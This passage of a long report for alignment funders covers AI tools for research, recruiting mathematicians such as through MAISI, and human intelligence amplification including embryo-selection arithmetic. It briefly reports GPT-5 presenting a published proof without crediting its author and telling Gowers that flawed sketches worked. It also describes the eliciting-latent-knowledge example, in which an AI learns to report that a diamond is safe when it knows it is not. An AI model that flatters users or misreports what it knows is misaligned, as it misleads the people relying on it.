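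It isn't clear that either result applies to alignment. Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* says Elicit searches academic papers and tends to work best in fields with experiments and concrete results. Much of alignment theory has no experiments and appears on forums. There seems to be no published test of how well any tool finds earlier alignment work, but a funder could commission one cheaply. Experts could pick 50 pairs of posts that make the same point in different terms, then measure how often a tool given one post finds the other.

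AI can also pass on a result without citing its source. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory and got an elegant proof. It was identical to one Noga Alon had published nearly three years earlier, but GPT-5 didn't mention Alon until someone asked again later. Without the source, a reader has the result but doesn't know whom to ask about it.

### Explaining papers and translating between agendas

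Reading papers often takes longer than finding them. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), one researcher said that AI had made writing search queries much faster, but that reading the papers still took the most time.

If AI systems can explain results accurately, even a result that only one person needs could be worth explaining. A human writer has to spend the same 60 hours on an explanation whether two people need it or a hundred. An AI system can write a new explanation for each reader in minutes, using code for a programmer and thermodynamics for a physicist.

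There is some controlled evidence that AI saves time when people look up facts in standard documents. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each took information from two trial protocols, one by correcting a spreadsheet that AI had filled in and the other by starting with an empty one. The median time was 90 minutes with AI and 150 without. This task is much easier than following a new argument, so we can infer little from it about alignment theory.

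Evidence on understanding is weaker. Two thirds of the people who tried a literature review system in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) said it greatly reduced the time they needed to understand documents, but this was their own impression. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a free system that answers questions using scientific papers. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts, and preferred the stronger version's answers 70% of the time and the smaller version's 51% of the time. But the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the human ones averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The experts may have just liked getting more information. They weren't asked whether they could do anything new after reading the answers.

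Translating between research agendas is harder still, because it requires an accurate account of two sets of ideas. The closest example is again from mathematics. When researchers discussed a new theorem about convex sets with GPT-5, it pointed them to a well-known paper on choosing between options when several goals conflict. Both results were about how many points are enough to approximate a whole set, but the paper looked so unrelated that the researchers could have mistaken the suggestion for an error. The connection led them to extend their theorem, which improved on the older result in the convex case.

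Something similar could help theorists like Yudkowsky and Christiano, whose programmes gain nothing from each other. But an AI could also wrongly equate two concepts. Wentworth needed new mathematics to show that two definitions of abstraction were equivalent, and a fluent explanation could not have replaced that proof. A sensible trial, which nobody seems to have run, would have each theorist check the AI's account of their own work, then track whether the other theorist uses anything in it.

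### Answering questions in place of a mentor

If AI could take over a quarter of the time that each fellow needs from a mentor, the mentors of 120 fellows could supervise 160.

AI can teach settled material. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But the teachers had given the tutor worked solutions to the problems, which nobody can do for an open question in alignment.

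A mentor also has to say when an idea won't work. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that GPT-5 Pro could explain why a reasonably precise idea of his was bound to fail, but when he had only a sketch, it tended to tell him that the idea worked and then write out details that failed under scrutiny. Newcomers mostly have sketches, and are less likely than Gowers to notice the mistake. Newer models may do this less often, but they are worth testing on ideas that experienced alignment researchers have already rejected.

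AI systems may also lack the knowledge that mentors have never written down. A system that has only read about alignment research may be like the middlemen in Collins's study who had never built a laser, but one that also runs experiments could learn some of this knowledge.

### Drafting write-ups from rough notes

If AI could have turned Wentworth's rough notes into the explanation that took him two months, other researchers would have had the result sooner and he could have returned to research.

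There is little evidence on how much time AI saves. *AISSISTANT* (2025) reports that an AI system for drafting review and perspective papers cut the time for a task from 99 minutes to 34, but only five people tested it. At that rate, Wentworth's two months would shrink to about three weeks. The real saving would probably be smaller, because much of the work is finding a good way to explain the idea. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) criticizes studies for concentrating on time and screening accuracy and neglecting the quality of the finished review. Feng and colleagues rewrote their agent's proofs before publishing them, partly because the originals were far too wordy.

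Gowers's experience is also a warning about rough notes, which are full of gaps. AI may fill a gap with a plausible step that the author never took, and the reader can't tell which steps are the author's. The author could ask the AI to mark every step it adds, and then check those steps first.

### Programmes that fund AI for human reasoning

Elicit sells subscriptions, so some of these tools no longer depend on donors. Donors can fund tools with few customers. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. People who work in this area usually look for something that individuals or groups do badly, such as forecasting or coordinating, and then ask what software would help. They see such software as a quicker way to improve human thinking than biological enhancement. But the same software could help a cartel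 coordinate, so they also have to consider who will use it.

For alignment, the obvious gap is testing. Companies have strong reasons to improve general search and explanation, but little reason to check whether their products correctly represent a small field's disputed theories. Funding a good test of this could therefore help more than funding another chatbot.

### Does an easy explanation leave the reader less able?

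Someone who gets a clear answer straight away may skip the effort that would have taught them the subject. Matuschak found that when he studied conceptual subjects with other people's flashcards, he could repeat the answers but would have struggled to explain the material to a friend. His understanding was less brittle when he wrote his own cards from a good text.

Experiments with AI suggest that the worry is justified, but that the harm depends on how people use the tool. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did even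 better in practice, and about as well on the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code.

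Researchers don't need to master everything they read. Someone who needs one lemma from another field can reasonably take it from an AI explanation, check it, and move on, but criticising or leading a research agenda requires being able to work with its ideas.

A programme the size of MATS could test this on its own fellows by giving 120 of them the same difficult paper and dividing them at random into three groups of 40. One group would have no AI, one would have AI that answers any question, and one would have AI that makes them attempt an answer first. A month later, everyone would try to extend the result using any tools they liked and then, without AI, look for an error planted in a related argument. With groups of 40, the test would reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the fellows with unrestricted AI extended the result just as well as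 the others but missed the error more often, they would have learned to use the result without learning to judge it, and the programme should switch newcomers to the AI that makes them try first.

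## Recruiting exceptional researchers

Explanations, mentors, offices and software mostly help people who already work on alignment or have decided to start. Wentworth thinks most of those people are working on the wrong problems, and wants to recruit a different kind of person.

### Wentworth's postmortem

Wentworth wrote *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024, after giving up hope that the field would settle on shared methods and progress faster. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He assumes this description is accurate and links to other posts that defend it. A funder who thinks experiments on today's models are useful therefore has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

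Wentworth's explanation starts with his two newcomers. Only the one with the easy problem keeps getting grants. He thinks AI companies choose between safety thinkers in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two of them. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other has a theory that might sometimes permit racing, so the executive makes that theory the company's official view.

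People also turn away from hard problems without being pushed. Wentworth's example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Suppose a camera shows a diamond in its vault, but the AI knows that a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. Rewarding the AI for answers that match the camera teaches it to say the diamond is safe. Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Carol, who wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back to an easier version. She may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI will do the rest. Wentworth thinks it is pointless to argue with these excuses, because she will always find another.

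Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. In his account, most newcomers arrive through university clubs run by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The clubs attract ordinary science and engineering students from ordinary universities, who don't know enough to see a way into the hardest problems. Physicists often see one as soon as they understand the problem, so he wants recruits at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on the qualification, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he doubts that a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, teaches comparable skills. He would also like the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't learn to value the same easy work.

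Replying to comments, Wentworth said he chose physics postdocs less for raw intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thinks someone who stays motivated could learn most of this alone. That brings him closer to the transmission view, since education could then fix part of the shortage, though it would take years.

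One commenter thought the rarer trait was a willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to show for it. Einstein took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it. A postdoc's CV is poor evidence of this trait, because universities mostly hire people who publish steadily.

Wentworth's evidence about physicists is also thin. He mentions the people at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment that first met in Berkeley in August 2024. They chose to attend an alignment conference, so we can't infer much from them about the average physics postdoc.

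### Yudkowsky's doubts about proven geniuses

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky warns that funders can't pay acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Such people usually proved themselves in fields where it is easy to tell quickly whether a result is good, and they might do much worse without that feedback. They probably don't know where the real difficulties are, and funders can't tell whether their work is good. Yudkowsky admits that very talented people are more likely to succeed than a random stranger, especially if they are young, interested and have done the reading. But he has more hope in a credible promise to pay a lot of money for good work after somebody has done it.

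Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree that most people can't do this research, but they disagree about how much a track record in physics or mathematics helps a funder find the few who can.

The career of Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and now works on AI safety, supports both of them. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, he calls it "the golden goose" to learn one area's tools and take them where nobody has used them yet. This is very close to what Wentworth hopes physicists will do. But Tsimerman also says he wants to win. When he realised he had a chance at the medal, he dropped his fun side projects for work that would matter most to the people judging him. Alignment has no comparable committee that can reliably recognise a solution, so a competitive recruit may aim for whatever the funder rewards.

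### How much ability matters

A few researchers produce a large share of all research. In 1926, Alfred Lotka noticed that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². If nobody publishes more than 100, about 6% of scientists write ten papers or more, and they write about 45% of all papers. This doesn't prove that ability is the cause, since early luck or a good laboratory can also make someone productive.

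Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule avoided part of this problem in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) by using a test that people take before their careers begin. They followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems and a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, a ten-point higher score would correspond to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from top-ten mathematics departments, though Fields Medals are so rare that this comparison depends on very few people.

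Everyone in the study was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, so the difference between contestants and everyone else is probably much larger. But the scores also reflect training. Tsimerman practised Olympiad problems for five hours a day before he won gold at 15, and he got a perfect score the next year.

Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than those from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. A funder could look for exceptional people whose careers stalled for lack of money. They should cost much less to recruit than famous professors.

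These results are about mathematics, where people can state a problem precisely and check a proof. Even there, Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians think contests encourage the wrong habits, because every contest problem has an answer and many research problems may not. Tsimerman disagrees and says contests teach people to keep working on a problem for hours when they are stuck.

Tsimerman also needed a good teacher. At Princeton, Peter Sarnak gave him a long reading list, then a problem that he solved, then a series of much harder ones. Tsimerman would work on one for a few months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak wanted him to learn what makes hard problems hard. At the end of his doctorate, Tsimerman still wasn't sure he could choose his own problems. Very few people in alignment could teach a recruit the way Sarnak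 taught him, so high ability alone may not be enough.

### How recruiters find people

The simplest method is a personal approach from someone who knows what the recruit could contribute. In 2010, Sarnak invited the mathematician Jonathan Pila to Princeton and made sure that Tsimerman heard him explain his new method. The method required a way to produce many points of a special kind, which was the subject of Tsimerman's dissertation. Eleven years later, Pila, Tsimerman and Ananth Shankar posted a full proof of the André–Oort conjecture, the work for which Tsimerman is best known. An alignment recruiter who can tell a mathematician that alignment research needs their theorem has a much stronger case than one who says that AI is dangerous, but has to understand both alignment and the mathematician's field to make it.

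Prizes reach people the recruiter has never heard of. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Such prizes suit people who can have a useful idea within weeks, but someone who needs three years can't live on the chance of winning. Yudkowsky's retrospective payments have the same weakness unless somebody lends the researcher money in the meantime.

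A recruiter can also describe the problem in terms from the recruit's own field. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British public research funder ARIA, asks for scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs that an AI will act as intended in it. *Announcing Timaeus* proposes singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models learn, as a bridge for mathematicians and physicists. It also says the field is short of senior people and mentors, which is a good reason to recruit established scientists. A professor who switches fields may be able to supervise others much sooner than a new graduate could. Timaeus planned to start with a course at the University of Melbourne, and the mathematics institute at the University of Sydney has held lectures on related topics. Mathematicians can hear about the problem there without leaving their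 own department.

Translation can distort the problem, however. A mathematician may prove a theorem about an idealised system that has little to do with real ones. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hopes its founders' experience will help. Some of them come from cryptography, which made progress by turning vague ideas such as secrecy into exact definitions and then building systems that met them. RESI plans to develop definitions and mechanisms together, since a failed mechanism may show that the definition was wrong. But a cryptographer can usually say what an attacker is trying to steal, while people still disagree about what it would mean for a superintelligent system to be safe.

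Conferences such as ILIAD let the two sides meet before either commits to anything, and could also become the separate venue that Wentworth wants.

Grants let researchers from other fields try alignment at little risk, because they keep their jobs, salaries and colleagues. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, began in 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, said that the field needed more independent ideas and expertise, and invited cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to apply. The project's research agenda also has sections for specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory. However, applicants can easily relabel research they were going to do anyway. A funder should ask them what they would work on without the grant, and be wary if the answer resembles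 the proposal.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The most ambitious attempt to recruit proven mathematicians is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Tsimerman co-founded and announced in September 2026. He is its scientific director. He had already taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, because he thought this work was best done inside a company that builds the models.

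Tsimerman had worried about AI for years. In 2025, he co-wrote a paper on ways that AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. He believes nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on questions without known answers. He hopes they can work out how groups of AI agents behave and prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He also wants to use the numbers inside a neural network to find out what it has learned. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) makes the case to a general audience.

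MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). That comes to about $333,000 per professor if it pays for only one group of 30, or about $83,000 if it pays for four groups, which is somewhat less than a MATS fellow seems to cost. The important number is how many keep working on alignment after they go home. If three in every 30 do, each one costs between $830,000 and $3.3 million.

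MAISI's first full semester starts in January 2027. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* says the institute will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and will sometimes publish lecture notes or blog posts instead of waiting for peer review. Tsimerman says that MAISI isn't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. That attitude is admirable in a director, but may be harder to share for a visiting professor whose university counts journal papers. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) might help, because the 32 mathematicians at the summit wanted universities to reward more kinds of work. They also called for lasting partnerships with AI companies and governments, including on AI safety.

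MAISI follows only part of Wentworth's advice. It recruits people with the technical knowledge he wants, but it will teach them existing theories quickly and introduce them to other safety organisations and company engineers. This should stop them from spending months on ideas that have already failed. It may also teach them which problems the field currently considers sensible, a judgement Wentworth thinks is wrong.

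Be Giant describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any company, but its scientific director, Tsimerman, works for OpenAI. That connection could give visitors better access to people who understand frontier models. It could also make it awkward for the institute to publish a result suggesting that OpenAI should stop training something. A funder should ask who decides whether to publish when Tsimerman has a conflict of interest.

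### Is AI making more mathematicians available?

AI has recently become very good at mathematics, and some young mathematicians are thinking about leaving. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said it had risen. About 76% expected permanent jobs to become harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

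If those answers are sincere, about 190 people in this sample alone have become easier to recruit. But the question was about a change in probability, so someone who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who is about to quit. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the survey began as a small questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But it came before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has probably lowered morale.

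Mathematicians who leave won't necessarily want to work on AI. In the survey, 55% disliked using it for research and 31% liked it. If AI solved the problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and six very happy. Someone who quits because AI solves problems first may not want to start on alignment theory, where the same thing could happen. Others have no plans to quit. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from professors to incoming students. Many were optimistic about their own work in the near future.

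Recruiters also face competition from the Simons Foundation (2026), which has announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI, and from financial firms, which have long sought the same people. Tsimerman tried finance as a student but went back to mathematics because he preferred long, open-ended projects. Alignment can offer those too, so recruiters may do better by describing the work than by trying to match a trading firm's salary.

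There may be little time to benefit from recruiting mathematicians. In July 2026, Tsimerman expected AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students. If he is right, MAISI has time for about three semesters, or 90 professors in total, before its recruits lose their main advantage. A funder who believes him should favor people who can start now over a scholarship that produces postdocs in 2032.

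A funder could measure the pool cheaply by offering 20 paid three-month trials to mathematicians who say they may leave. The number of applicants would show how many want to work on alignment, and a follow-up a year later would show how many had stayed.

### How recruitment fails

The most likely failure is that a brilliant recruit makes no progress. Even if each of 30 recruits has a 5% chance of making progress on a hard problem, there is a 21% chance that none of them will. A funder therefore can't conclude from one unsuccessful group that recruitment doesn't work.

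It is also hard to tell a useful failure from a wasted year. Sarnak could because he knew the problems well enough to see what Tsimerman had learned from each attempt. A funder could do the same by asking recruits every few months to explain exactly where their best idea failed, then asking someone who has worked on the problem whether they learned anything from the explanation. This would reward people like Wentworth's first newcomer for understanding a hard problem, even if they have no results.

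Recruits can also end up making AI more capable. Skills that might help someone understand a neural network are useful for building a better one, and AI companies can pay more than a nonprofit and offer other interesting work. DeepTech describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, spent about six weeks with the company's model Claude on the Riemann proof. Introducing 30 professors to company engineers could easily produce several job offers. If two of them work on alignment and four speed up the development of more powerful systems, the programme may have done more harm than good. A grant can't stop people from changing jobs, but the funder can find out where everyone is working two years later and count those who moved to capabilities against the programme.

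The third danger is to mistake prestige for fit. When Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni wrote that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager" (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). The comparison is a little unfair, because a famous director can attract other mathematicians, and that would be valuable even if he never proved anything about AI himself. But fame is much less useful for the 30 people who follow him, because their job is to do the research.

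For those places, a recruiter could pay candidates to spend two weeks on an open alignment question and have experienced researchers judge the write-ups without seeing the candidates' names. Two weeks is long enough to see whether a prizewinner notices the difficulty in the question or, like Carol, quietly replaces it with an easier one, though it is too short to find out who can tolerate years of confusion.

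## Raising human intelligence

If nobody alive can solve alignment, even a perfect recruitment campaign will fail. Some people who fear this want to make future researchers more capable than any so far.

### Why smarter people might be necessary

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and can't reliably tell when they have found one. They compare the field to alchemy. An alchemist who wrongly believes he can turn lead into gold should feel less sure than a nuclear physicist who really can, but the alchemists kept fooling themselves. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill everyone before researchers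 could correct the mistake, so they would have to get alignment right on the first superintelligence they built.

Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could test it by comparing satellite clocks with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. Such people would also be easier to trust than an AI of the same ability, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions.

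Alchemy is an awkward example, though, because Isaac Newton, one of the most capable scientists who ever lived, spent decades on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they want people far more capable than Newton, but nobody can test the claim on anyone alive today.

They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies. Enhancing a large number of people would take years or decades, so AI development would have to stop first. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that smarter people might help even if they can't solve alignment, by designing better treaties or by speeding up medicine and science until there is less reason to rush towards AI.

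Benson-Tilsen also wants a pause, but worries that people will waste it. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen argues that if only one long-term solution exists, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. A funder can use this to compare a biology grant with a policy grant. It also means the biology is worth little to someone who thinks a long pause is impossible, unless AI turns out to be much further away than they expect.

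### Methods and how far along they are

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would be an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance, and no existing test could measure it. Benson-Tilsen labels the numbers in the overview's summary table as made up.

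The overview argues that higher intelligence could be easy to produce and useful even though evolution hasn't produced it, because evolution had weaker selection to work with and some old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but most people who might have one now can eat more.

Benson-Tilsen most favours choosing or changing the DNA a child starts life with. Researchers compare many people's DNA and test scores to estimate the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, then add these up into a polygenic score. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pick the embryo with the highest score. A stronger method would build a better genome than that of any of the couple's embryos, by editing stem cells or by repeatedly recombining chromosomes in the laboratory and keeping the best results.

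The overview estimates that such methods could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations. The scores it relies on explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about one third, so the child's expected IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. In a group with that average and the usual spread, about one in 9,000 would pass the seven-standard-deviation mark. These estimates hold only if the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the observed range.

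The main obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Sperm and eggs acquire the right marks as they develop, but an edited cell grown in a dish doesn't have them. Nobody yet knows how to set them reliably enough to produce a healthy baby.

Editing genes in adults' brain cells would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. But the editing tools have to reach a huge number of cells, they damage some DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations.

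Brain-computer interfaces read and write electrical signals through implanted electrodes. Nobody knows how to write software that would do useful thinking for the brain, so Benson-Tilsen would rather use them to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, within one person or between two people. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

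Brain emulation means scanning a brain and running it as software, which its operators could speed up, copy and improve. Scientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second, but they know very little about the slower changes that thinking also needs. A partial success could be dangerous, because an imperfect copy might have distorted values, and what people learned from making it could help them build AGI.

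### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can buy today. Its expected gain is

expected gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × *s*.

*E*(*n*) is the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. *r* is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ among siblings, and *s* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. About half the variance in IQ is between children of the same parents, so *s* is 15 × √½, or 10.6 points. With ten embryos, *E* is 1.54. If *r* is 0.4, the best-scoring embryo should exceed the average one by 1.54 × 0.4 × 10.6, or about 6.5 IQ points.

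The correlation has to be measured between siblings because parents are choosing among siblings. Across a whole population, a score can reflect much more than the direct effects of genes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says that some early scores partly detected whether people came from well-off families. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out that people also choose partners with particular traits. If tall people tend to marry thin people, variants for thinness will look as if they make people taller. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families.

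The best current figure for siblings comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo selection. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company tested its September 2026 model on about 40,000 siblings, and that the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. The correlation is the square root of that, or about 0.44.

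| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain if *r* = 0.40 | Gain if *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 points | 11.6 points |

Nucleus estimates almost the same gain for ten embryos, 7.2 points. The 14.3-point gap it also advertises is between the best and worst embryos, but parents who don't select would get an average one.

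Even 7 points is optimistic. The 19% is the company's own figure, all the siblings had European ancestry, and nobody has followed selected children to see how they turn out. The estimate also depends on whether the seller has corrected for measurement error in the test. If a short test has a reliability of 0.6, this correction raises a measured correlation of 0.35 to 0.45. The correction is legitimate when the errors are random, but without it the gain from ten embryos would be 5.7 points.

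Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. According to a Nucleus press release on Fitt Insider, most women go through three to six IVF cycles before having a baby, at up to $25,000 each, and many embryos stop being viable within days. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to produce a baby. If each transfer has a 50% chance of success and the parents try the embryos in order of score, starting with the highest, the expected gain from ten embryos falls from 7.1 points to about 5.2.

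### What a higher average does at the extreme

A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If the average rises by 7.1 points and the spread stays the same, about one in 174 does. The share above 160 rises from one in 32,000 to about one in 4,800, a nearly sevenfold increase.

But a sevenfold increase would still produce few people with IQs above 160. Suppose 10,000 children a year are born after embryo selection. If their average IQ would otherwise have been 100, the number above 160 rises from 0.3 to 2.1. If their parents are unusually able and the average would have been 120, it rises from 38 to 142. If 1% of those 104 additional people chose to work on alignment, each year's births would eventually provide about one more researcher. One IVF cycle for each of the 10,000 families could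 cost up to $250 million in total, although most parents would presumably pay for it themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares want many people who are more intelligent than anyone alive today. Embryo selection can't produce them, because increasing the number of embryos from ten to a hundred adds only 4.5 IQ points. A funder who accepts their argument should look at research on stem cells and the epigenome instead.

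### What is for sale and what is legal

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025. The company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). A competitor, Herasight, also screens embryos.

Radar Digital reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that there isn't enough evidence of safety and benefit to offer polygenic screening to patients, and that choosing embryos for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus hadn't shown that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

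The division's complaint is compatible with a real average gain. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two siblings also has the higher IQ about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but still wrong for more than a third of pairs.

Neither the society's opinion nor the division's ruling bans the service. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Nucleus Genomics*, the company has limited some services in the United Kingdom and India, where selecting embryos for certain characteristics is illegal.

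Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Stein reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company is testing its technology on cells and isn't trying to raise intelligence. But Benson-Tilsen points out that almost the same techniques would serve both purposes, and expects parents' demand for healthy children to pay for much of the development.

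### Waiting for the children

If parents chose an embryo in early 2027, the child would turn 15, the age at which Tsimerman won his Olympiad gold medal, in late 2042. If the child earned a doctorate at 26, that would be in 2053 or 2054.

The stronger methods would take longer because somebody has to develop them first. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that the technical work might take 5 to 10 years with much more money. The first children would then reach the ages of 15 to 20 between about 2047 and 2057. Another commenter expects regulators to wait for one lightly modified generation to grow up before allowing larger changes, and guesses that the whole process would take about 50 years.

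Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. The counterargument is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a slow solution still has some chance of being ready in time. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Suppose amplification would be able to prevent a catastrophe by year 50, and a grant brings that forward to year 40. The grant then helps whenever AGI arrives between those years.

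| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance it hasn't arrived after 20 years | Reduction in risk from a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 12% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 20% | 1% | 0.01 percentage points |

The first two rows use Benson-Tilsen's rates, and the third shows how quickly the benefit disappears for someone who expects AGI sooner. The calculation also assumes that amplification is certain to work. If it had a 10% chance of working, the benefit in each row would be a tenth as large. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is so close, partly because AI has seemed poor at producing new ideas. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes that view harder to maintain.

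Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods, which might seem faster, to take decades too unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Each experiment would take months or years, and a volunteer who tried a treatment for a year would provide a single data point. Researchers can test safety on animals, but they can't learn much about human reasoning that way. Volunteers also get better at IQ tests with practice, so it would be hard to tell whether a treatment had worked. Genetic methods, by contrast, start with data from the huge number of people who already carry the relevant variants.

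### Enhanced people might speed up AI

*HIA and X-risk part 2* is Benson-Tilsen's own list of ways amplification could make things worse. The most important is that clever people might use their abilities to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen separates research that scales up proven ideas, which needs enormous computing power, from research that looks for new ones. Researchers can look for new ideas on an ordinary computer, so regulators would struggle to detect this work. Progress in it is also limited mainly by the quality of people's ideas, which amplification would improve.

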